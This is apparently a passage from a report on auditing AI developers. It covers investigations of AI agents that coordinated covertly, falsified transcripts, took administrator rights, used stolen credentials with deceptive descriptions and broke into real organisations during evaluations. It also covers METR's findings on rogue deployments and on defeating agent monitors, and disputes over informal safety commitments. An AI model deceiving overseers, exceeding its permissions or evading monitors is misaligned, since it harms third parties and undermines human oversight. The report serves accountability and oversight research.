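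2. For each message, they had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the command that posted it, and try other methods if the first search failed.
3. They sorted the results according to whether the search had found the command, only the author, or neither.

The search found the command for 93 messages. For six more it found a likely author but not the command, in most cases because the transcript broke off too early or because a reset of the agent's software environment had erased that part of the record. One message had no identifiable author. (The report's table lists seven messages in the middle group, which would bring the total to 101, but the difference hardly affects the result.)

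The investigators concluded from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts captured a smaller share, a bit over 90%, because so many had small gaps. A separate estimate, based only on the resets, put the loss from them at 3% to 4%.

These figures are uncertain because they come from a sample of 100. One author was missing, so the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from agents outside the dataset is 4.7%. Seven commands were missing, so the upper bound on the share of activity that was not captured is about 13%. Both bounds assume that the AI agent's matches were correct.

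The percentages are also based on messages rather than agents, so agents that posted little are as easy to miss as small internal trials are in a sample of requests. Dozens of them could be missing without much effect on the result, and an agent that only read the board would not affect it. The sample also does not cover agents that communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the shared repository. The investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully, and they saw agents exchanging some information outside the repository.

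Even with these reservations, the test was very useful, because before it nobody could say whether 285 transcripts were most of the evidence or a small part of it.

### What the investigators took on trust

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had, but they had no independent copy to compare them with. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests, and the investigators could not rule out alterations they had missed. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had already obtained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had made important changes to the board, but they could not rule this out.

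On the first of the seven questions, the transcripts identified the models that had taken part but could not show where else OpenAI had used them. OpenAI stated that the main model was a research model it had not intended for production, and it used its right to redact some of the context about how it had trained and used the model. The agreement did not cover whether the model had contributed indirectly to OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data. The investigators therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word about internal deployment, even though they had read an agent's private reasoning.

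The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, and no times for individual actions. Under Ezell and colleagues' proposal, the developer would have recorded those times. OpenAI said it did not have enough days or computing power to reconstruct them. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, and estimated when other actions took place from the number of steps in between.

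They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered easy cases. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes. The overall sequence of events is probably right, but two actions a minute apart may be in the wrong order.

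The investigators had most of the record but still couldn't answer some questions. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The investigators could not confirm that from a transcript of the attack, because the evidence would be in the training records.

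### Relying on AI to read the logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), too long for the three investigators to read in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the transcripts and wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators then checked selected passages by hand.

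The investigators describe these assistants as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The assistants also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The assistant that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second assistant suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

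There was also a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific instance of it lying to them, but were not confident they would have detected one.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A person can check an assistant's report that an agent used a stolen password by reading the relevant passage, but would have to read every transcript to be sure that no agent did something. The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one type of behaviour. One looked for agents that had considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack. It returned ten results, of which the investigators judged between three and six to be genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The search would have had to miss a great many cases for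 the conclusion to change, since more than 1,000 agents were involved.

Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain. The investigators acknowledge that their searches could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. They also did not have time to absorb much of the final analysis for some searches, including one for attempts to evade security systems.

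### Transcripts that nobody had searched

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April.

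All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps run cybersecurity evaluations. In each exercise, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. An auditor who relied on the prompts would have concluded that the tests were sealed off, although the transcripts contained evidence that they were not.

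In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. When Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July, it could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review, so the evidence was not especially hard to find once someone looked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had watched some high-risk evaluations live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It names third-party evaluations as the largest omission. Anthropic also acknowledges that both it and Irregular could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Auditors should therefore also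 request records from any contractors a developer uses.

The first review was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that its AI-assisted search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. As at OpenAI, the gap became clear when outsiders were due to examine the data.

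Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four again is only weak evidence that the search works. If each incident had a 47% chance of detection, a search would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

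Less severe cases emerged later. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic's review of evaluation transcripts found attempts to enter or interfere with federal, state and local government sites. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to perform example tasks on random web pages. It came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip, dated 18 July. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic told the police about it only shortly before the disclosure in October. These cases do not contradict Anthropic's September statement, which covered only incidents as severe as the first four, but they show how much a severity threshold can leave out.

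| Incident | Who found it | Record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were responsible | Hugging Face's forensic evidence; later, OpenAI's transcripts | At least a week before OpenAI realised |
| Three break-ins during tests with Irregular, from April | Anthropic | Evaluation transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
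| Fourth break-in, January | Anthropic | Transcripts that its first search had missed | About seven months |
| False police tip, 18 July | Anthropic | Evaluation transcripts | More than two months before the police heard |

Evaluators outside the developers also hold relevant records. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties, though Anthropic's experience suggests treating a first scan as provisional.

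Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would receive all the transcripts and be able to sample from the relevant models. METR could then rerun parts of the incidents, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do with the main model. Anthropic was still planning the review at the end of August.

Such a review was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. If the company had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the ones from the January break-in would have been gone long before anyone searched for them.

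## Can an audit find promises that were never written down?

People seldom keep records of their conversations as complete as an agent's transcript. If an executive assures an investor over dinner that the company will hold back a product, the only evidence may be their memories, which may differ. Before an auditor can check whether the company kept the promise, they have to find out that it was made and then work out what it meant.

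### Four kinds of commitment

Some informal commitments are public, such as a promise that a company announces on its blog but never puts into a policy, so no employee has the job of carrying it out. Others are spoken assurances to an investor or a government, or understandings among executives and staff, such as two founders' agreement that neither will approve a launch without the other. Still others are side agreements that change the terms of a written contract. For example, a contract might require a developer to monitor a customer's use of a model for misuse, but the account manager has promised by email to switch the monitoring off for three months.

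| Commitment | Trace it may leave | Who else knows of it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement never turned into policy | The published text; budget requests that refer to it | Anyone who read it |
| Spoken assurance to an investor or government | Calendar entries, follow-up emails, the other side's notes | The investor or the officials |
| Understanding among executives or staff | Chat messages; habits that no policy explains | Colleagues, some of whom may have left |
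| Side agreement | Emails with the customer; refunds or settings that do not fit the contract | The customer |

An understanding among staff is probably the hardest to find, since no outsider knows of it. A side agreement is easier to trace but more likely to mislead, because the auditor has a signed contract and no obvious reason to look further.

### What scores of written commitments leave out

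Stelling et al. and Stanford's CRFM both took the commitments they scored from published text, so a promise outside that text could not affect a company's score.

Omitting unwritten promises can make a company look more reliable than it is. Suppose a developer has made ten written commitments and kept eight. A study that checked its conduct against those commitments would score it at 80%. If the developer has also made five spoken promises and kept one, it has kept nine of 15 promises, or 60%. The researchers could not calculate the second figure, because they have no way to learn about the spoken promises. A developer that makes the promises it is more likely to break only in conversation could therefore score better than one that writes everything down.

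A published pledge outside the safety framework is easier to include, provided someone thinks to look for it. The researchers would still have to decide what the company had promised, which may not be clear from the wording.

### How financial auditors look for side agreements

Financial auditors worry about side agreements, which can change whether a transaction counts as a sale. Suppose a software company sells $2 million of licences in December, and the sales manager privately tells the customer that it can return them in March. The contract and the invoice are genuine, but the company may not be entitled to record the sale yet.

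One way an auditor can find unwritten promises is through a confirmation, a letter asking the customer to state the terms of the deal, including any agreement outside the contract. The customer replies directly to the auditor. The PCAOB's standard on fraud suggests this method for sales. It fails if the customer helped to conceal the arrangement. It can also fail if an accounts clerk answers the letter without knowing what the sales manager said, so the auditor should write to the person who negotiated the deal.

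The same standard suggests asking sales staff and the company's own lawyers about unusual terms. Questioning them separately makes sense because the salesperson knows what the customer heard and the lawyer knows what the company approved. If only one of them has heard of a right to return the licences, the auditor has reason to investigate.

The auditor can also compare conduct with the contract. If a customer owes payment within 30 days but regularly pays after 120, and the seller never complains, the two may have privately agreed to later payment. Similarly, large returns in January suggest that December's sales may have had unwritten terms.

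Near the end of the audit, managers sign written representations that they have disclosed everything relevant, which can include side agreements. Under the PCAOB's rules, these statements are evidence but do not replace the auditor's other procedures. Under the international standard, ISA 580, they are necessary but not sufficient on their own. If other evidence contradicts a representation, the PCAOB requires the auditor to investigate and to reconsider how far to trust management's other statements. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor will not issue a clean opinion.

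A chief executive can honestly sign a representation that is wrong, because they may not know what an account manager promised. The representation is useful mainly because it gives managers a reason to ask colleagues before signing and makes it harder to claim later that nobody raised the subject.

All these methods developed around transactions, in which a known customer has paid or owes a known sum, but a safety promise may have no customer and no price. Four disputes over what AI developers promised give some idea of how well the methods would work for such promises.

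### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

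OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it had never received close to 20%. The team drew on a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. Five said access became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff forced the board to reverse its decision, but one said the team had been short of compute from the start.

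All of these sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike partly supported their account under his own name, writing that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a team member, who said that managers often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

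OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Two months later, five US senators asked OpenAI in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, what steps it was taking to keep the pledge or, if it was not keeping it, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied that OpenAI would continue to keep its promise, which he described as covering safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI said it had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. NDTV reported that Altman restated the commitment in a post the next day.

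The sources and the company could both be right, because they were describing different promises, but the 2023 announcement fully supports neither version. In it, OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said that many teams would contribute, so it is hard to argue that the whole 20% belonged to the team. But OpenAI also described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If it later counted that product work towards the 20%, it was using a broader definition than the one it had published.

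The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. If OpenAI's compute in July 2023 is set at 100, they would require roughly the following:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% in every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

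If OpenAI provided 1 unit of compute in the first year, it was on schedule under the last reading but had supplied only a twentieth of what the first reading required. Under the last reading, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027. The pledge was for 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. If a company's compute then grows fivefold, 20% of the original amount is only 4% of the new total. Summaries that mention 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" leave out the date limit.

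Comparing conduct with the promise would have been the best audit method here. Compute logs and quarterly budgets should show how many chip-hours each team used, and refused requests probably left messages or tickets. An auditor could have calculated and reported the percentage under each of the three readings. By questioning the team's leaders and the people who set the budget separately, the auditor would have learned even sooner that nobody had agreed on a definition.

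The other two methods, confirmations and written representations, would have helped less. An auditor could not have asked a customer to confirm the pledge, because OpenAI had made it to the public. A written representation that OpenAI was honouring the pledge would have been nearly useless, because an executive could have signed it in good faith under the last reading of the pledge even if the team had received almost nothing. A better representation would have specified the base, the deadline, the kinds of work that counted and the amount supplied so far.

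### What companies promised the UK

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give UK researchers early access to new models (New Statesman, 2023). That November, at the AI Safety Summit, he announced that governments and companies would work together to test models before release. The AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, would do the testing. UKTN (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Sunak also said that the institute would prepare to assess the next generation of models before companies deployed them in 2024.

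In 2024, critics accused companies including OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking a commitment to give the institute access to models before release. Others looked for the commitment and could not find it. The summit's published documents supported the idea of testing but did not clearly oblige any named company to submit its future models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. His comment left it unclear whether Anthropic had promised such testing.

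A similar question arose when Google DeepMind shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model in March 2025. Google missed the deadline if the companies had promised access before release, but it may have kept its word if they had promised only to cooperate on testing.

A developer's later conduct cannot show whether it made an unwritten promise. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic may have been keeping an old promise, or it may have wanted the institute's expertise on a model it considered dangerous.

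Confirmation fits this case best of the methods financial auditors use, because there was a specific counterparty, the government. An auditor could have asked the responsible department which companies had agreed, which models the agreement covered, how long before release the institute would get them, and what would happen if it found a problem. The auditor could then have asked each company the same questions. Officials usually keep notes of such meetings, and notes from 2023 would be better evidence than anyone's recollection a year later.

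The government would not have been a neutral witness, though, because a prime minister hosting a summit had reason to make the agreement sound firm. A company facing a release deadline might have been inclined to remember it as loose. If their answers differed, the auditor might have had to report that there was no shared commitment. That finding would still have been useful in November 2023, when much of the press and public thought there was one.

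A written representation could also have helped if each company had used it to list every commitment it had made to a government about access to its models. The auditor could then have compared the list with Sunak's public statements and asked about anything missing.

### What Anthropic told investors

The dispute about Anthropic rests on much weaker evidence. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 and presented them as among the most capable available, several people wrote on internet forums that they had expected it to hold back. One said he had come away from an October 2022 conversation with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believing that the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but would not release the most capable ones. According to others, an early investor had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not "meaningfully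 advance" the frontier.

Another participant in the discussion described a looser early strategy of thinking carefully about when to release a model. Sceptics also doubted that a company could have raised billions of dollars while telling investors that its products would always be second best. Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in September 2023, ties the development of more capable models to safety measures but does not include the alleged promise to stay behind competitors.

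These are all recollections from after the event, and some are second-hand. They suggest that some people who spoke to Amodei expected restraint, but they do not show that he promised it. A listener can easily mistake a description of current plans for a commitment about the future.

The two recollections would also lead an auditor to different tests. To check a promise not to advance the frontier, the auditor would look at the models Anthropic trained, including those it never released. To check a promise about releases, the auditor would compare each model Anthropic released with the best competing product on its launch date. Training a frontier-advancing model without releasing it could have broken the first promise without any customer noticing, but would not have broken the second.

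An auditor would therefore need to know the promise's terms before comparing Anthropic's conduct with them. Even then, Anthropic's model releases would look the same whether it had broken a promise, openly changed its plans or never promised anything.

Confirmations would be more useful. The auditor could write to each early investor separately and ask what the company had told them about its plans for releasing models, because asking whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier would suggest the answer. If several investors independently described the same assurance, and one could produce an email or notes from the time, the claim would be much stronger. But many of them have probably read the public argument, and their memories may have changed to fit it.

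An investor who heard such an assurance may have lost nothing when Anthropic released a leading model, and may have gained a great deal. Unlike a customer unhappy about a broken side agreement, that investor would then have little reason to tell an auditor about an old conversation.

### The "founding agreement" in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, tested an informal commitment more thoroughly than any other case. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his early contributions at $38 million, while Courthouse News gives $45 million. Musk said he had given the money to an organisation that would develop AI for the good of humanity, and that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned it into a money-making business.

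In his first suit, in 2024, Musk claimed that the two men had breached a "Founding Agreement", partly by letting Microsoft obtain OpenAI's most valuable technology in return for billions in funding. OpenAI replied that there was "no founding agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk", according to South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI slams Elon Musk’s claims as ‘incoherent’*. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyers called the agreement "make-believe" in a later filing. In his second suit, Musk moved the phrase to the back of the complaint and dropped its capital letters, which OpenAI's lawyers mocked in a filing quoted by Fortune (2024). By then he was also alleging fraud, racketeering and false advertising.

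The best evidence for a promise was a series of emails. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure while the case continued. Courthouse News reported that she noted there was no contract or gift document with terms apart from the emails. She still rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought the donations subject to specific commitments. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but not sufficient, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and called whether the donations had created a charitable trust a "toss-up". She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

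Whether the donations had created a trust was a toss-up, and Fortune (2025) reported that the judge would have been inclined to stop the conversion if they had. One law professor told the magazine that OpenAI was like a grown child whose parents cannot dictate its career.

In May 2025 the judge dismissed Musk's claim that the emails formed an express contract, which is one the parties make in words. She let him pursue a claim for an implied-in-fact contract, which a court infers from how the parties behave. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) reproduces both rulings. They decided whether Musk had stated a claim that a court could hear, not whether the implied contract existed.

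The trial lasted about three weeks in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict. The jury never decided the central question, whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its founding mission and profited from doing so (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he planned to appeal.

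The trial ended without a finding on what OpenAI's founders had promised one another, even though the parties had emails, sworn testimony and a court's power to order disclosure. The case therefore does not prove that the founding agreement was imaginary, or that OpenAI broke it. An auditor with the same emails would probably have been no better able to decide whether they were binding. But the auditor could have reported in 2018 or 2019 that a major donor seemed to attach conditions to his money and that no document recorded them.

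The trial also produced an example of how asking for a signature can test a spoken assurance. Altman testified that Musk had wanted complete control of a proposed for-profit subsidiary in 2017. According to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ AI Safety Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told jurors that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days, but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman is Musk's opponent in the case, but if his account is accurate, the other founders learned from the refusal that they should not rely on the assurance. An auditor can likewise learn from a manager's refusal to confirm a spoken promise in writing.

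A confirmation letter would have been more useful still, mainly because an auditor could have sent it while Musk was still donating. The auditor could have asked him each year what conditions he attached to the money, and then asked Altman and Brockman whether they accepted them. If they did not, all three would have known about the disagreement in time to settle it or stop the donations. Musk sued four years after his last contribution, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

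## Can an audit find internal use that has no release record?

Undocumented internal use leaves more evidence for an auditor than a spoken promise, which may survive only in people's memories. A model has to run on somebody's chips, and its use usually leaves log entries. Deciding when the use began is harder, because a model can become part of a research company's daily work without anyone launching it.

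### How a model comes into internal use

Suppose a developer is eight weeks into training a new model. An engineer loads the latest checkpoint onto a few chips so that five researchers can try it. One of them finds it is good at fixing code, trains it further on the company's own software and connects it to the tool that starts experiments. A second team asks for access. Two months later, 300 people rely on a model derived from that checkpoint, and the model can launch training runs by itself.

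Each step toward internal use probably left a record, such as a scheduler job, a training log or a change of permissions. But nobody asked to release a model, so a procedure that begins with a release request never started. An auditor who asks for the deployment date will get either no date or several different ones.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why release records are missing more often for internal use than for external use. Customers want a stable product, so the developer has a reason to number its versions and announce changes, whereas internal users tolerate constant change. Staff may regularly retrain an internal model, connect it to other AI systems, or split it into variants that develop separately.

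Internal use can also start long before a launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. Anthropic also kept "helpful-only" snapshots, which lack the usual safeguards, and used one in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology.

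In that case, Anthropic did mark the start of internal use. Before giving staff access to Mythos Preview, it held a 24-hour review that included checks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). Such a review gives an auditor a date and a decision to examine, but not for variants that a team makes later.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too.

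The broader definition is more useful to an auditor. Suppose a company gives its public chatbot model permission to change training code. A search for unregistered models would not flag it, because the model is on the release register. But the company approved the model for answering customers, and nobody may have assessed what it could do with access to the code.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined laws and proposals from 2025 and found three gaps through which internal systems could escape oversight: unclear scope, one-off assessment and unequal information.

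The scope is unclear partly because research and use overlap. When a model writes code for its successor, it is doing the company's work, and researchers may also be studying its performance. A developer could call this research, which some rules exempt, or deployment. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators instead judge a system by whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it has weaker safeguards than the public version. By that standard, the checkpoint in the example above was in use once 300 people relied on it, and arguably once it could start experiments.

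One-off assessments suit products that stay the same between versions. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then retrains it daily and adds tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change minor, it never had to assess the model again. An auditor who checks only whether the January assessment took place would find nothing wrong.

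Both problems are harder to correct because regulators know less than the companies do. Regulators can learn about a released model from users, journalists and competitors, but they generally learn about an internal one from the company. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let officials request code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model used only inside the company.

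### What companies must file, and who checks it

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the volume of requests or how much the company depends on the results.

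The EU rules are harder to interpret. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper, following an earlier legal analysis, read this exemption as too narrow to include systems used to speed up commercial model development. Delaney and colleagues say only that the EU rules arguably address internal use.

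| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The same, plus a registration statement every two years | A general safety framework; a detailed report when a model goes on the market |
| When changes to a model require an update | When they meet the company's own criteria | The same | When the company has reason to think they have undermined its safety case |
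| Who compares the filings with the actual systems | The law provides no mechanism | The law provides no mechanism | Regulators may request more documents, if they know what to ask for |

The detailed EU report is the most informative of these documents. In it, signatories of the Code of Practice must describe how they have used the model, including to develop or test other models. According to Kwon and Casper, this requirement does not apply to a model that stays inside the company, because the model never goes on the market. But they also cite a recital of the AI Act under which building a model into a system that a company puts into service can count as placing the model on the market. If that applies to internal systems, the detailed report should be due for the models in them too. Kwon and Casper do not resolve this conflict.

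New York's registration statement identifies the developer but does not list its internal models. In both states, the regulator receives summaries without the underlying test results and incident logs. A summary can therefore omit a model without anything in the filing showing that it is missing.

A voluntary review by METR (2026) suggests what a regulator might find by looking further. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI automating the company's own research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of staff who used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

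METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out. A state official with only a summary would have had less evidence than METR did.

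### What METR learned inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the widest attempt so far to learn about internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of waiting for a model's release, so a model could be in scope even if the company never planned to sell it.

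Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

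METR mainly examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the company's efforts to find and stop it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an employee started every undocumented deployment. If no employee knew about a deployment, interviews would not reveal it, and the auditor would have to find it in the logs or on the chips.

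METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises how the companies used and monitored agents. The agents did significant engineering work. When progress was easy to check, as in reimplementing a program, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were weaker at strategic judgement and at acting covertly. The companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

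A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. Current models have to do much of their planning in writing, so METR thought these models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

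METR could check some of its evidence independently, but relied on the companies for the rest:

| Question | What METR could test | What it took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| What can the models do? | Results on benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | That these were the company's most capable models |
| How do staff use them? | Little beyond public information | The companies' accounts |
| Does a model's written reasoning reveal its plans? | Experiments with misleading reasoning; performance without written reasoning | Details of the models' design; statements that the company had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible |
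| Does monitoring work? | Part of Anthropic's system | The companies' descriptions of their other monitoring |
| How often do agents misbehave? | Cheating in METR's own tasks; public reports | Incidents that companies reported privately |

The assumption taken on trust that matters most to an auditor looking for unlisted models is that METR received the most capable ones. Running a model could show METR what it could do, but not whether the company had a stronger one. The company's strongest model could also change during the assessment. Mythos Preview, for example, became available to Anthropic's staff eight days after the window opened.

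The agreements gave METR more independence than its earlier ones, since no company had the right to approve the public report. However, a company could leave without public notice any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. If companies with poor internal controls are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will make the industry look better than it is. Readers cannot tell whether any company left, because the public report would not mention it.

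METR also let companies redact or anonymise information about themselves, and noted a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships. It tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety, so the report was not designed to show which one best tracks its internal models and computing.

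METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but does not appear to have published one by early November. On 5 November it released a different kind of study, an 11-week review of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the review covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. It also covered an unreleased model from 2022.

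The reviewers knew the recent models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that Anthropic used other code names internally. These labels were enough to compare test scores over time. But an auditor would need the internal names or a hash of each weights file to match the models to logs and check whether the list was complete.

An earlier Anthropic system card had reported that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR arrived at a higher figure, 1.9, because it had data from newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), but outsiders who had only the released models could not have made the calculation.

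### The model OpenAI paused and restored

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn its staff's access to an internal model and later restored it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests.

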